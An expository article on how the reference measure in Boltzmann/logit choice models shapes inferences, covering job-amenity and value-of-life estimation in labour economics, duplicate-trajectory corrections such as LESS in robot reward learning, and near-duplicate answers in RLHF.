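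Sanokowski and colleagues note that the winning latent version can be read as a softmax over latent actions only if the integral of exp(reward/temperature) over all x is finite. The reward depends on x only through tanh x, so as x grows, the action approaches its limit and the reward levels off. The integral is therefore infinite unless the reward falls without bound near the limits. GenPQR excludes this case by requiring a finite reference measure. The algorithm can still run, because it optimizes the return directly and adjusts the temperature to hold entropy near its target, but on most tasks of this kind no Boltzmann choice model corresponds exactly to the algorithm's objective.

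An observer who inferred the reward from such a controller's actions would get it wrong by the shift derived above. Suppose the controller approximates a softmax whose reference measure is flat in x over a wide but finite range, at temperature λ, and the observer assumes the reference measure is flat in the executed action a. The density of actions is then proportional to exp(R(a)/λ)/(1 − a²), and the observer infers the reward R(a) − λ log(1 − a²). This overestimates the reward of an action of 0.99, relative to an action of 0, by 3.92λ. For a six-motor arm with every motor at 0.99, the error is 23.5λ.

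## Estimating job amenities when workers choose from a continuum of jobs

In a labour market, the reference measure can represent how many jobs of each type a worker actually comes across, whereas the designer of a control algorithm is free to choose it. Economists arrived at this interpretation while fixing the usual derivation of the logit. It affects any attempt to use the jobs people take to estimate how much they value amenities, meaning everything about a job apart from the pay.

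A job's type y is a list of its features, such as the risk of a fatal accident. A worker's utility from a job is U(y) + σε, where U(y) is the utility from pay and amenities, ε is random noise, and σ is the temperature, 1/β, which scales the noise.

### Why noise at every point fails

Independent Gumbel noise produces the logit on a finite menu, but it doesn't work when every point of a continuum gets its own draw. The largest of n independent Gumbel draws with scale σ is distributed like a single draw shifted up by σ log n, so among equally good options the noise raises the best one by about 6.9σ if there are a thousand and 13.8σ if there are a million. Any interval of job types, however short, contains infinitely many points, so the best utility in every interval would be infinite and no job would be the best. The economists Stephen Cosslett and John Dagsvik each found a way around this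 in 1988, so the question that Peeters and colleagues left open in 2020 already had an answer.

Malmberg and Hössjer (2012), in *Argmax over Continuous Indices of Random Variables*, spread n offers over a space with density λ(x) and give each offer a value m(x) plus independent exponential noise with mean σ. As n increases, the best value grows like σ log n, but the distribution of the best offer's position converges to one with density proportional to λ(x) exp(m(x)/σ). The density of offers therefore acts as the reference measure.

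In the paper's commuting example, offers are spread evenly over a disc of radius 100 around the worker, σ is 1, and each unit of distance lowers utility by 0.05. The distance r to the best offer then has a density proportional to r exp(−0.05r), which peaks at 20. The worker would most like a job at zero distance, but the number of offers in a thin ring at distance r is proportional to r. An analyst who saw only the distances and assumed that offers were spread evenly over distance would infer that the worker most likes to travel 20 units.

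The result depends on how quickly large values of the noise become rare. With bounded noise and some regularity conditions, Malmberg and Hössjer find that the best offer ends up where m is highest. With Pareto noise, which produces very large values much more often, its position follows λ and m has no effect. Exponential noise lies between these extremes, and Gumbel noise has the same kind of upper tail.

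### A random pool of prospects

Cosslett and Dagsvik attached the noise to individual prospects instead of job types. A worker draws a random pool of prospects, each with a type y and a taste shock ε, and takes the best. The pool is a Poisson process with intensity m(dy) e^(−ε) dε, so the number of prospects in any region of types and shocks has a Poisson distribution whose mean is the integral of the intensity over that region, and the numbers in separate regions are independent. The expected number of prospects with a type in the set B and a shock above c is m(B)e^(−c). If m(B) is finite, so is this number, but it grows without limit as c falls, so the pool contains infinitely many prospects with very low shocks and only a few with high ones.

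The best utility is below z exactly when the pool contains no prospect with U(y) + σε > z. A Poisson count with mean Λ is zero with probability e^(−Λ), so the calculation needs only the expected number of such prospects. For a given y, the shock has to exceed (z − U(y))/σ, and integrating e^(−ε) from there upwards gives exp((U(y) − z)/σ). Hence

Λ = ∫ exp((U(y) − z)/σ) m(dy) = e^(−z/σ) Z, where Z = ∫ exp(U(y)/σ) m(dy),

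P(best utility ≤ z) = exp(−e^(−z/σ) Z).

This is a Gumbel distribution with location σ log Z and scale σ. Its mean is the log-sum value σ log Z plus 0.577σ.

For the choice probabilities, take a set B of job types and write Z_B for the part of Z that comes from B. The best prospect in B and the best prospect elsewhere are independent. The probability that the overall winner comes from B is therefore the integral, over z, of the density of the best utility in B times the probability that everything else is below z:

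∫ (Z_B/σ) e^(−z/σ) exp(−e^(−z/σ) Z_B) exp(−e^(−z/σ) (Z − Z_B)) dz.

Substituting t = e^(−z/σ) turns this into Z_B ∫ e^(−tZ) dt, with t running from 0 to infinity, which equals Z_B/Z. In other words,

p(dy) = exp(U(y)/σ) m(dy) / Z.

There is also an intuitive explanation, which Malmberg and Hössjer give for exponential noise. A prospect of type y exceeds a very high threshold with probability proportional to exp(U(y)/σ). Because exponential noise is memoryless, all the prospects above the threshold are equally likely to be the best. The probability that the best prospect is of a given type is therefore proportional to the number of prospects of that type times the chance that each exceeds the threshold.

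Maddison, Tarlow and Minka (2014), in *A\* Sampling*, use this construction, the Gumbel process, to draw exact samples from continuous distributions. The process assigns each set B a random maximum with location log m(B). Adding a bounded function to the shocks multiplies the density of m by the exponential of that function, so utility and the logarithm of the measure add. A single point usually has measure zero, and its maximum is then the lowest possible value. Molchanov and Strokorb (2018), in *Max-Stable Random Sup-Measures with Comonotonic Tail Dependence*, point out that this can hold at every point while every small ball around a point still has a proper maximum. A worker will never meet a job with a fatality risk of exactly 3.44 per 100,000, but will meet jobs with risks close to that.

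### Availability as the reference measure

Dagsvik (1993), in *Discrete and continuous choice, max-stable processes and independence from irrelevant attributes*, calls the normalized version of m the opportunity distribution, which gives the fraction of feasible options with each combination of features. As the noise grows, choices approach this distribution, so an indifferent worker takes a job at random from those available. Dagsvik also proves that, if utility is additive and shocks are independent of types, a continuous version of independence of irrelevant alternatives implies that the intensity of the shocks is exponential.

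In one application, Dagsvik models working hours as a choice among jobs with different hours h and wages w. The density of chosen jobs is proportional to exp(v(h, w)) g(h, w), where v is the value of a job and g is the density of jobs on offer. A peak at 40 hours a week among chosen jobs could mean that people like working 40 hours or that employers mostly offer 40-hour jobs.

Because m now counts jobs, it does not depend on the choice of coordinates, and its overall size is also meaningful. If a worker meets twice as many prospects of every type, the expected best utility rises by σ log 2, and the worker is more likely to prefer some job to staying at home.

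### Dupuy and Galichon's estimates

*A Note on the Estimation of Job Amenities and Labor Productivity* (Dupuy and Galichon, 2015; later revised with data for 2017) applies this model to both sides of the labour market. A worker of type x values a job of type y at α(x, y) + w(x, y) plus noise of scale σ₁, where α is the amenity and w is the logarithm of the wage. The employer values the match at γ(x, y) − w(x, y) plus noise of scale σ₂, where γ is productivity as employers perceive it. Wages adjust until workers and employers want the same matches. In the theory, both intensities are flat, so every unit of job-type space supplies equally many prospects.

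If π(x, y) is the density of observed matches, inverting the two softmax formulas gives

α = σ₁ log π − w + c(x) and γ = σ₂ log π + w + d(y),

where the data leave the functions c and d open. Without wages, an analyst learns only about the sum α + γ, because a match may be common either because workers like it or because employers do. Wages separate the two, since workers accept less pay for a pleasant job and employers pay more for a productive worker. Choice data alone do not determine σ₁ and σ₂. Dupuy and Galichon estimate them by assuming that α and γ are linear in a short list of variables.

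The sample consists of 3,454 full-time workers from the March 2017 Current Population Survey. Each job's fatality rate is the 2012 to 2016 average for its occupation and industry. The mean rate is 3.44 deaths per 100,000 workers, with a standard deviation of 13.05. Official data did not break deaths down by occupation within each industry, so Dupuy and Galichon assumed that the two were independent.

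Raising risk by one standard deviation, which adds 0.0001305 to the probability of death, lowers a job's amenity by 0.023 (standard error 0.009). This is equivalent to a pay cut of about 2.3 per cent. Dividing 0.023 by 0.0001305 gives about 176 years' pay per statistical death. At the sample's average wage of $17.95 an hour, and assuming 2,000 hours a year, that is $6.3 million, matching the value of a statistical life that Dupuy and Galichon report. An ordinary regression of log wages on risk and other variables gives $9.7 million, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

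They attribute the gap to how workers sort into jobs. Differentiating the formula for α with respect to risk shows that the dislike of risk equals the wage gradient minus σ₁ times the slope of log π. The wage regression therefore overstates the dislike when the density of matches rises with risk. The paper's final formula has the wrong sign on the last term, so it links the overstatement to sorting into safe jobs. Only the sorting correction depends on the reference measure, because π is a density.

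The computation in fact uses a different measure from the theory. The argument for this has no source behind it. Write φ for (α + γ)/(σ₁ + σ₂), f and g for the densities of workers and jobs, and a and b for the terms that make the totals come out right. In the theory, matches have density exp(φ − a(x) − b(y)), and integrating over dy must give f(x). In the sample, Dupuy and Galichon replace the integral with a sum over the n observed jobs and require

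Σⱼ exp(φᵢⱼ − aᵢ − bⱼ) = 1/n.

Let aᵢ = A(xᵢ) + log n and bⱼ = B(yⱼ) + log n. The condition becomes (1/n) Σⱼ exp(φᵢⱼ − A − B) = 1, which in a large sample approaches ∫ exp(φ − A − B) g(y) dy = 1. This agrees with the theory if A = a + log f and B = b + log g. The predicted matches don't change, but b also appears in the wage formula, with coefficient −σ₁. Replacing b with B lowers the predicted wage of job type y by σ₁ log g(y), exactly as if workers met jobs with intensity g instead of a flat one. The estimates therefore rest on the assumption that workers meet each type of job in proportion to the number of filled jobs of that type. This assumption is more plausible than a flat intensity, and it doesn't depend on whether the analyst measures risk in deaths or in the logarithm of deaths.

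### Common jobs and attractive jobs

The distribution of filled jobs may still differ from that of the jobs workers encounter. Jobs with high turnover, for example, come onto the market more often. Suppose the true intensity is ρ(y) times the assumed one. Like a Jacobian factor, ρ can move into the exponent, so the estimated amenity is the true one plus σ₁ log ρ(y). A job type that is twice as common as assumed produces the same matches and wages as one whose amenity is higher by σ₁ log 2. Observing wages therefore doesn't distinguish preferences from availability, though it does distinguish workers' preferences from employers'.

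The estimate of σ₁ is 0.046, so σ₁ log 2 is 0.032, which is larger in magnitude than the estimated effect of one standard deviation of risk, −0.023. If each standard deviation of risk makes jobs 10 per cent rarer among a worker's prospects than among filled jobs, the true effect is −0.023 − 0.046 log 0.9 ≈ −0.018, and the value of a statistical life falls to about $5.0 million. If it makes them 10 per cent more common, the value rises to $7.5 million, and the standard error does not include this uncertainty.

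The same problem is larger on the employers' side, because σ₂ is 2.233. The next table lists exp(estimate/σ) for each estimate, using the relevant σ. This is the factor by which the relative rate of encounters would have to differ from the assumed rate to account for the whole estimate without any difference in preferences or productivity.

| Estimate | Value | Scale of noise | Relative encounter rate that would explain it |
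|---|---|---|---|
| Amenity: one standard deviation more risk | −0.023 | 0.046 | 0.61 |
| Amenity: public sector | −0.062 | 0.046 | 0.26 |
| Amenity: public sector × schooling | 0.081 | 0.046 | 5.8 |
| Perceived productivity: female | −0.404 | 2.233 | 0.83 |
| Perceived productivity: Black | −0.108 | 2.233 | 0.95 |

Dupuy and Galichon interpret the last two estimates as signs of discrimination. On these figures, though, employers who simply met 5 per cent fewer Black applicants than the workforce would suggest would generate the same coefficient without valuing anyone less. (Discrimination could of course be the reason that they meet fewer.)

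The interaction between schooling and the public sector is more robust. It measures how much more a worker with extra schooling values a public job over a private one, which is the kind of double difference that did not change with the measure in inverse reinforcement learning. Any ρ(y) that is the same for all workers cancels. A ρ that varies with schooling could explain the interaction, but the variation would have to be extreme. Workers with an extra standard deviation of schooling (2.24 years) would have to meet public-sector jobs 5.8 times as often, relative to private ones.

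The split between amenity and availability matters for predicting the effects of a policy, but not for predicting choices in an unchanged market. Dupuy and Galichon simulate a safety programme that caps every job's risk at 16.5 deaths per 100,000, and predict that 3.1 per cent of workers would change jobs and the mean wage would fall by 3.9 per cent. They treat the whole coefficient on risk as a dislike of danger. If part of it reflects how rarely workers come across dangerous jobs, making those jobs safer would not necessarily make workers come across them more often.

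### What data on offers would settle

In the Poisson model, even a perfect survey of job satisfaction could not show whether workers often choose a type of job because it is common or because it is attractive. The utility of the chosen job is independent of its type, because the set B affects only the factor Z_B in the integral for the chosen job's type, whatever the value of z. People in common jobs and people in attractive jobs are therefore equally satisfied on average.

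Knowing which jobs workers are offered would help separate their preferences from their opportunities. Beffy, Blundell and colleagues (2012), in *Labour Supply and Taxation with Restricted Choices*, study workers who can't freely choose their hours. They show that preferences can be identified if the distribution of offers is known, and vice versa. They also develop conditions for identifying both. Dagsvik and Jia (2014), in *Labor Supply as a Choice among Latent Jobs*, take up the problem for ordinary cross-section data. Capéau and Decoster, in *Some insights from an estimated Random Utility/Random Opportunity model on Belgian data*, are mainly interested in the distinction itself. They ask whether older people work less because they enjoy it less or because they get fewer or worse offers, and simulate what would happen if some of the age differences in opportunities disappeared.

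For housing, Dagsvik suggests estimating the opportunity distribution from statistics on the number of houses of each kind. The equivalent for jobs would be a count of vacancies, ideally broken down by the type of worker who could get them. Records of formal job offers are less suitable. People receive offers mostly from employers they applied to, so the offers already reflect their preferences. The best evidence would come from an experiment that assigns the options at random, because the experimenter then knows m.

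### When nearby jobs share their noise

The Poisson model gives every prospect its own shock, even if two jobs are almost identical. A worker's shocks for two jobs in the same office would more plausibly be similar. Resnick and Roy (1991), in *Random USC Functions, Max-Stable Processes and Continuous Choice*, allow for this by treating utility as a random function over a continuum of options. They assume the function is upper semicontinuous, so that some option attains the maximum. For max-stable functions, they derive explicit formulas for where the best options lie. On the Gumbel scale, max-stability means that the pointwise maximum of several independent copies of the function has the same distribution as the original, shifted up by a constant. Molchanov and Strokorb extend the results to spaces that aren't compact, and show that the set of best options is still independent of the utility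 they yield.

In Dagsvik's version, the utilities of different options are correlated because each Poisson point contributes to all of them. Each point has a location t and a shock ε, and the utility of option x is the largest value of v(x, t) + ε over all points. In an invented example, jobs lie along a road of length 1, the shocks are spread evenly over the road, and v(x, t) = −10|x − t|, with σ = 1. A worker chooses the job nearest to the point that gives the highest utility, so a job's weight is the integral of exp(−10|x − t|) over the stretch of road that is nearer to it than to any other job. With jobs at 0.2 and 0.8, both weights are 0.181 and each job gets half the workers. After a third job opens at 0.9, the weights are 0.181, 0.134 and 0.103, and the shares are 43, 32 and 25 per cent. The new job draws most of its workers from the job at 0.8, which violates independence of irrelevant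 alternatives.

If the third job opened at 0.8, the two jobs there would share the half that one had before. Doubling the number of jobs at a location doubles its weight under independent shocks, but adds nothing here. The relevant measure is the spread of the shocks along the road, which counting vacancies would no longer reveal. Malmberg and Hössjer describe an extreme case in which all the noise is a continuous random function of location. As the number of offers grows, they expect the value of the best one to approach the maximum of that function plus m, provided the offers cover the whole space. Their density λ then has no effect.

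This raises the question of coordinates again, because a modeller who uses continuous noise has to say how quickly it varies from one option to the next, and usually assumes a constant rate. Noise that varies at a constant rate along fatality risk varies at a changing rate along the logarithm of fatality risk. If all jobs are equally good apart from the noise, and edge effects are small, the best job is equally likely to fall anywhere on whichever scale the modeller used for the noise.

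## Learning from robot-arm demonstrations when many trajectories are alike

In the last example, a second job at the same spot drew workers only from the job already there, because the two shared all their noise. Robot movements can also be nearly identical. Suppose a person guides a robot arm past a laptop to show how it should carry a cup. That demonstration is one trajectory out of a continuum, and it has countless near-copies, with the elbow a little higher or the wrist a little later. A Boltzmann choice model treats every near-copy as a separate option, so movements with many near-copies get more probability than movements with few, even when people like both equally.

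*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) proposes LESS ("Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections"), a model that divides a trajectory's weight by the density of similar trajectories. The idea goes back to an old objection to Luce's rule.

### Debreu's duplicates

The economist Gérard Debreu raised the objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book. Economists usually illustrate it with red and blue buses, but Blavatskyy (2024), in *Debreu's choice model*, notes that Debreu's own example was musical. A listener chooses between a Debussy quartet and Beethoven's eighth symphony, and is then also offered the same symphony under a different conductor. If the listener likes all three equally, Luce's rule lowers the probability of choosing the quartet from a half to a third. But someone who doesn't care about conductors would presumably still choose the quartet half the time.

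In *Probabilities of choices among very similar objects*, Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1963) imagine a tray with one cup of tea and two cups of coffee. They doubt that a person who prefers tea would take coffee more often, but Luce's rule allows this because when choice is entirely random (β = 0), each cup is equally likely and coffee is taken twice as often as tea. The problem comes from the reference measure, which should perhaps give equal weight to the two drinks instead of the three cups.

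Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, give a numerical example with a train and three buses that differ only in colour. A traveller choosing between the train and any one bus takes the bus 60 per cent of the time. When all four are available, the traveller takes each bus 20 per cent of the time and the train 40 per cent. Luce's rule can't produce both results. The first implies a bus-to-train weight ratio of 3 to 2 for each bus, which would make the train's share of the full menu 2/11, or 18 per cent.

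Their alternative is the attribute rule, in which the traveller first picks an attribute by a Luce-type formula and then picks an option that has it. The probability of choosing option s from menu A is

p(s, A) = Σ (wₓ / W_A) × (ηₓ(s) / ηₓ(A)), summing over the attributes x of s.

Here wₓ is the value of attribute x, and W_A is the total value of the attributes in the menu. The intensity ηₓ(s) is the degree to which s has x, and ηₓ(A) is the sum of these intensities over the menu. With a value of 3 for "bus" and 2 for "train", the train is chosen with probability 2/5 however many buses there are, and the buses split the other 3/5.

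Options can also overlap partially. In another of their examples, airline r flies to two destinations, s only to the first and t only to the second. Travellers care only about the destination and like both equally. Against s alone, r gets all the travellers to the second destination and half of those to the first, or 3/4 of the total. It also gets 3/4 against t alone. With all three airlines available, r gets 1/2, whereas Luce's rule, applied to the pairwise results, would give 3/5.

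Gul and colleagues prove that, given a sufficient variety of options, two conditions characterize the attribute rule. Removing duplicates must not change the choice probabilities of the other options, and a weakened form of Luce's independence must hold between sets that share no attributes. They also stress that attributes depend on the chooser. If a traveller cares about colour, a red bus and a yellow bus are not duplicates, however similar they are in other ways. An analyst therefore has to infer the attributes from choices, not from the objects alone.

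### The LESS density

LESS needs a vector of features φ(ξ) for each trajectory ξ, such as the hand's average height above the table and its distance from the laptop. The reward R depends on the trajectory only through these features. With β = 1, the density of a trajectory is

p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / D(ξ), where D(ξ) = ∫ s(φ(ξ), φ(ξ′)) dξ′.

The function s measures how similar two feature vectors are, so D(ξ) is large when many trajectories have features like those of ξ. Bobu and colleagues give an example with one path that goes left and three similar paths that go right, all with the same reward. The Boltzmann model gives each path a probability of 1/4. If the right-hand paths have similarity 1 to each other and 0 to the left path, LESS gives 1/2 to the left path and 1/6 to each of the others. This is the attribute rule with a single attribute per path. Graded similarity extends the idea to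 a continuum, where two trajectories rarely have exactly the same features.

A common choice for s is the Gaussian kernel exp(−|φ − φ′|²/2h²), whose bandwidth h determines how close two trajectories must be to count as alike. The following properties of h are derived from the formula, not taken from a source. If h is much larger than the range of the features, every trajectory resembles every other, D is constant, and LESS reduces to the Boltzmann model. LESS also reduces to the Boltzmann model if h is very small and a computer replaces the integral with a finite sample, because each sampled trajectory then resembles only itself. A useful bandwidth is wide enough to cover several neighbours but narrower than the distance over which the density of trajectories changes much.

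The kernel also leads LESS to give extra weight to trajectories at the edges of the feature space. Suppose there is one feature, and the trajectories are spread evenly over its range from 0 to 1. A trajectory at 0 has neighbours on only one side, so D is half as large there as in the middle, and LESS doubles the trajectory's weight. With four features, a trajectory in a corner of the feature space gets 16 times the weight of one in the middle. A smaller h shrinks the affected region but doesn't change the factor at the corner.

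### One path on the left, three on the right

Bobu and colleagues ran a version of the four-path menu as a user study with 80 people. The 37 people in the test condition saw one path to the left and three similar ones to the right, and 41 per cent of them chose the left path. The Boltzmann model predicted 23 per cent and LESS predicted 47.5 per cent.

Both predictions follow from a split of 47.5 to 52.5 between left and right when each side has a single path. LESS keeps this split. The Boltzmann model counts the right-hand side three times, which gives the left a probability of 47.5/(47.5 + 3 × 52.5), or 23 per cent.

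How strongly the result favours LESS depends on the uncertainty in that starting split. The following calculations are mine and don't come from a source. A share of 41 per cent corresponds to 15 of the 37 people. If each person had a 23 per cent chance of going left, as the Boltzmann model predicts, 15 or more would do so only 1.4 per cent of the time. If the chance were 47.5 per cent, as LESS predicts, 15 or fewer would do so about 25 per cent of the time, so the data are compatible with LESS. Both calculations treat the 47.5 per cent starting share as exact. When the two extra paths appeared, the odds of going left fell to 0.75 times their earlier value, while LESS predicts a factor of 1 and the Boltzmann model a factor of 1/3. If the starting share is itself an estimate from about 40 people in the control trial, the standard error of this factor on a logarithmic scale is 0.46, which puts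 the Boltzmann prediction 1.8 standard errors away and the LESS prediction 0.6. This is decent evidence for LESS over the Boltzmann model, but I wouldn't call it decisive on its own.

The menu had four discrete paths, so the study tested how duplicates are treated but not the kernel or the continuum. The attribute rule would also have predicted 47.5 per cent. Setting the similarity among the right-hand paths to 0.63 instead of 1 would reproduce the 15 out of 37 exactly, but one free parameter can always be adjusted to match one number.

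The same data show how duplicate paths can distort an inferred reward. In the four-path menu, 15 people chose the left path and an average of 7.3 chose each right-hand path. An analyst who applied the Boltzmann model to these counts would conclude that the left path is twice as attractive as any other, although people slightly preferred the right when each side had one path.

### Learning too much and too little

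When a robot infers a reward from a demonstration ξ, D(ξ) cancels from any comparison between candidate rewards because it is the same under all of them. LESS and the Boltzmann model therefore differ only in the normalizer.

In an invented example, a robot knows ten paths. Nine carry the cup low (φ = 0) and one carries it high (φ = 1). The candidate rewards are φ and −φ, and the robot starts out considering them equally likely. After a high demonstration, the Boltzmann odds in favour of φ are

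e² × (9 + e⁻¹)/(9 + e) ≈ 5.9.

LESS counts the low paths once between them, so both 9s become 1s and the odds are e, or about 2.7.

| Demonstration | Favoured reward | Odds under LESS | Odds under Boltzmann |
|---|---|---|---|
| High path (rare type) | φ | 2.7 | 5.9 |
| Low path (common type) | −φ | 2.7 | 1.25 |

Under the Boltzmann model, most people would carry the cup low whatever they preferred, so a low path is weak evidence of their preferences and a high path is strong evidence. If people choose as LESS describes, Boltzmann inference gives too much weight to demonstrations in sparse regions of feature space and too little to those in dense regions.

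This pattern is common but not universal. An exception can occur with a third type that has a single path. Suppose one candidate reward is 1 for both the rare and the common type and −3 for the third, while the other candidate is zero everywhere. A demonstration of the rare type then favours the first candidate by a factor of 1.49 under LESS and 1.10 under the Boltzmann model. The Boltzmann factor is smaller because the first candidate gives the common type the same reward as the rare one, so the many common paths raise that candidate's normalizer.

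Bobu and colleagues measured the effect in simulation, using 1,200 sets of demonstrations from a LESS chooser and another 1,200 from a Boltzmann chooser. They scored each inference method by the probability it gave to the true reward. As expected, each method did significantly better than the other on demonstrations from the chooser it matched. The simulation shows that a mismatched model makes inference worse, but the evidence that people resemble the LESS chooser still comes from the four-path study.

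### Demonstrations on a seven-joint arm

Twelve people then gave demonstrations on a real robot arm with seven joints. Their true rewards are unknown, so Bobu and colleagues compared how consistent each model's inferences were. LESS was more consistent than the Boltzmann model when the robot learned from single demonstrations, and less so when it learned from pooled ones.

LESS may do better with single demonstrations because it corrects for the robot's choice of trajectories. The robot can't integrate over every trajectory, so it uses a finite set. Under the Boltzmann model, the density of this set in feature space acts as the reference measure, so a different set can yield a different reward. LESS divides out this density. Another remedy, common in work on driving, is to correct for how the trajectories were sampled. Pooling may hurt because k demonstrations raise the normalizer to the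 k-th power, which multiplies any error in its logarithm by k. LESS also has to estimate D, which adds another source of error that pooling multiplies.

Consistency is also a weaker virtue than accuracy. A method that returned the same wrong reward every time would score perfectly.

### From trajectories to features

The effect of LESS on the reference measure takes a short derivation, which has no source behind it. Let m be the reference measure on trajectories, and let n(φ) be the density of features that it implies. The Boltzmann model gives features a density proportional to exp(R(φ)) n(φ). Under LESS, the density is proportional to

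exp(R(φ)) n(φ) / ∫ s(φ, φ′) n(φ′) dφ′.

The integral is a smoothed version of n. If n is continuous and positive, the integral approaches n(φ) times a constant as the kernel narrows, so n cancels, leaving exp(R(φ)).

Describing the trajectories in other coordinates, and treating those as flat, multiplies m by a Jacobian factor ρ(ξ), and n(φ) by the average of ρ over the trajectories with features φ. The new n also cancels, because it still appears in both the numerator and the integral. If one analyst describes arm movements by joint torques and another by hand positions, they will therefore predict the same distribution of features, and infer the same reward from the same demonstrations, provided they use the same features. They can still disagree about which of several trajectories with identical features a person will take, because that still depends on m.

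LESS thus replaces a measure that is uniform in the trajectory's coordinates with one that is uniform in the features. This is probably an improvement, because engineers choose features that people care about, whereas joint angles describe the robot. But the features are also coordinates, so the model still depends on the choice of parameterization.

Suppose the only feature is the average height z of the hand above the table, from 0 to 1 metre, and the reward is −4z. One analyst gives LESS the feature z, so the density of heights is proportional to exp(−4z), with an average of 0.23 metres. Another gives it z², which orders the trajectories in the same way. This introduces a Jacobian factor of 2z, so the density of heights is proportional to z exp(−4z), with an average of 0.42 metres. If the analysts instead infer a reward of the form −θz from demonstrations that average 0.42 metres, the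 first estimates θ at about 1 and the second at 4, so the second concludes that the person cares about four times as much about height.

Adding a feature that doesn't affect reward can do the same thing. Suppose the arm's maximum sideways reach is proportional to its height, so the possible combinations of height and reach fill a triangle. If sideways reach is the second feature, LESS spreads the weight evenly over the triangle. The density of heights is again multiplied by z, even though the person is indifferent to reach.

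A change of units matters at any practical bandwidth. It is harmless only in the limit of a narrow kernel, where it multiplies the density by a constant. With a bandwidth of h = 0.1 and heights in metres, two paths 5 centimetres apart have a similarity of 0.88. If someone records the heights in centimetres and leaves h at 0.1, the similarity is practically zero. With several features, their relative scales determine which differences make two trajectories distinct.

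### Asking people what is similar

Gul and colleagues would derive the attributes from choices. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead show a person three trajectories and ask which two are most alike. They train a neural network to place similar trajectories close together and dissimilar ones far apart, then use its output as the features for learning rewards. Each trajectory of their simulated arm is a list of 2,037 numbers, but the simulated person cares about only four features, such as distance from the table and whether the hand holds the cup upright.

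They did not use these features in LESS, but the answers are relevant to the scaling problem because enough of them would favour one scale over another. A person who finds heights of 10 and 20 centimetres about as similar as 20 and 40 is judging height on a logarithmic scale, while a person who finds 10 and 20 clearly closer may be using a linear one.

In the user study, the learned features predicted people's preferences significantly better than the alternatives, but the effect was much smaller than in simulation. The researchers attributed this partly to the difficulty of judging robot movements on a screen. Some participants also struggled to trade off the features, so their similarity judgements may have depended on their preferences. That would be a problem for LESS, which requires a measure of similarity separate from the reward.

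### Later models that state their measure

Two later models address the reference measure explicitly, without adopting the LESS correction. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) model the person as choosing a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state, with density proportional to exp(β × expected return). If someone takes a slightly long route to work four days running, those days are evidence about the person's habits under this model, whereas a Boltzmann model of trajectories with a known reward would make the route no more likely on the fifth day.

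Policies form a continuum, so Laidlaw and Dragan specify a base measure. They use an independent Dirichlet distribution over the action probabilities in each state, with its parameter α set to 0.2. This base measure is an assumption about how consistent people are. With six actions and no effect of reward, the chance that a person does the same thing on two visits to a state is (α + 1)/(6α + 1), by a short calculation that again has no source. The chance is 55 per cent at α = 0.2, 29 per cent at α = 1 and close to 17 per cent when α is very large.

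On recordings of people playing Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted players' actions no better than chance in any of the three kitchens, while the new model did nearly as well as one trained to imitate human players. The new model differs from the ordinary one in both the object of choice and the measure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

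Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, return to robot arms. Their method infers a short program that describes a person's intent, such as putting the utensils in a pot in order of size, from one to three demonstrations. Given a plan, the probability of a trajectory τ is proportional to

q(τ) exp(−β × cost(τ)),

and zero if τ is infeasible or breaks the plan's constraints. Here q is the motion planner's own distribution over ways to carry out the plan, so near-copies count as often as the planner proposes them. The method raised success rates by 34 percentage points over planning with a vision-language model alone after one demonstration, and by 28 points after three, though these figures compare whole systems.

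The normalizer in this model is the average of exp(−β × cost) over the planner's proposals, so it is high when a large share of the possible executions are feasible and low-cost. A method that ranks plans by their log-sum value will therefore favour plans that are easy to carry out well, whereas LESS would treat many of those executions as duplicates. There is a case for not correcting here, because a person with an unsteady hand has good reason to prefer a movement that still works when it goes slightly wrong, and such a movement has many good near-copies. Whether near-copies should get extra weight depends on whether people choose among finished trajectories or aim at one and miss a little.

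### Near-duplicate answers

Most later work on duplicates concerns the training of language models, where annotators choose between answers and a reward is inferred from their choices with a softmax model. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) repeats the four-path menu with text. Each query contains one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. A large majority of annotators prefer GPT-4's style, but the learned reward ranks GPT-3.5's answers higher. If annotators choose at random among the answers in the style they like, and 70 per cent prefer GPT-4's, each GPT-4 answer gets about 23 per cent of the choices and the GPT-3.5 answer gets 30 per cent. Under this assumption, the ranking is wrong whenever the majority is below 75 per cent.

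Comparing two answers at a time removes this problem, but duplicates can still matter when annotators disagree. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that the standard estimate ranks answers by their average win rate against all the others in the data. Adding copies of an answer will therefore raise the rank of any answer that usually beats it. They prove that adding a near-copy can change the standard estimate substantially, however close the copy is to the original.

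To correct for near-copies, Procaccia and colleagues weight each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. On a square with answers at three of its corners, the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a near-copy is added beside the third answer, the pair has a combined weight of 0.42 and the other two weights hardly change. In a test with descriptions of Paris and simulated annotators, adding near-copies changed the top-rated topic from romance to art under the standard method but made little difference under the weighted one. Procaccia and colleagues caution that this single constructed case doesn't show how often near-copies cause problems in practice.

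The weights are volumes in an embedding space, where another model represents each text as a list of numbers. As with LESS, the reference measure is flat in the features. On a line from 0 to 1 with answers at 0, 0.5 and 1, the weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Squaring the coordinate moves the middle answer to 0.25 and changes the weights to 0.125, 0.5 and 0.375, although the answers and the annotators' choices are the same.

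## Learning driving preferences from sampled trajectories

A motion planner for a self-driving car generates many candidate trajectories and picks the best one. Researchers who infer rewards from human driving often use such a planner to estimate the normalizer by summing exp(β × reward) over the trajectories it generates. The inferred preferences then depend on how often the planner generates each kind of trajectory.

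Methods that learn driving preferences from sampled trajectories estimate the normalizer because they can't compute it exactly. Five seconds of driving, with a speed command and a steering command every 0.1 seconds, is a list of 100 numbers, and the normalizer is an integral over all such lists. Dynamic programming gives the exact answer when there are few states, but the positions and speeds of several cars have too many combinations. Muench, Oliehoek and Gavrila (2020), in *Diversity in Action*, call the normalizer the "most daunting task" in this kind of inference.

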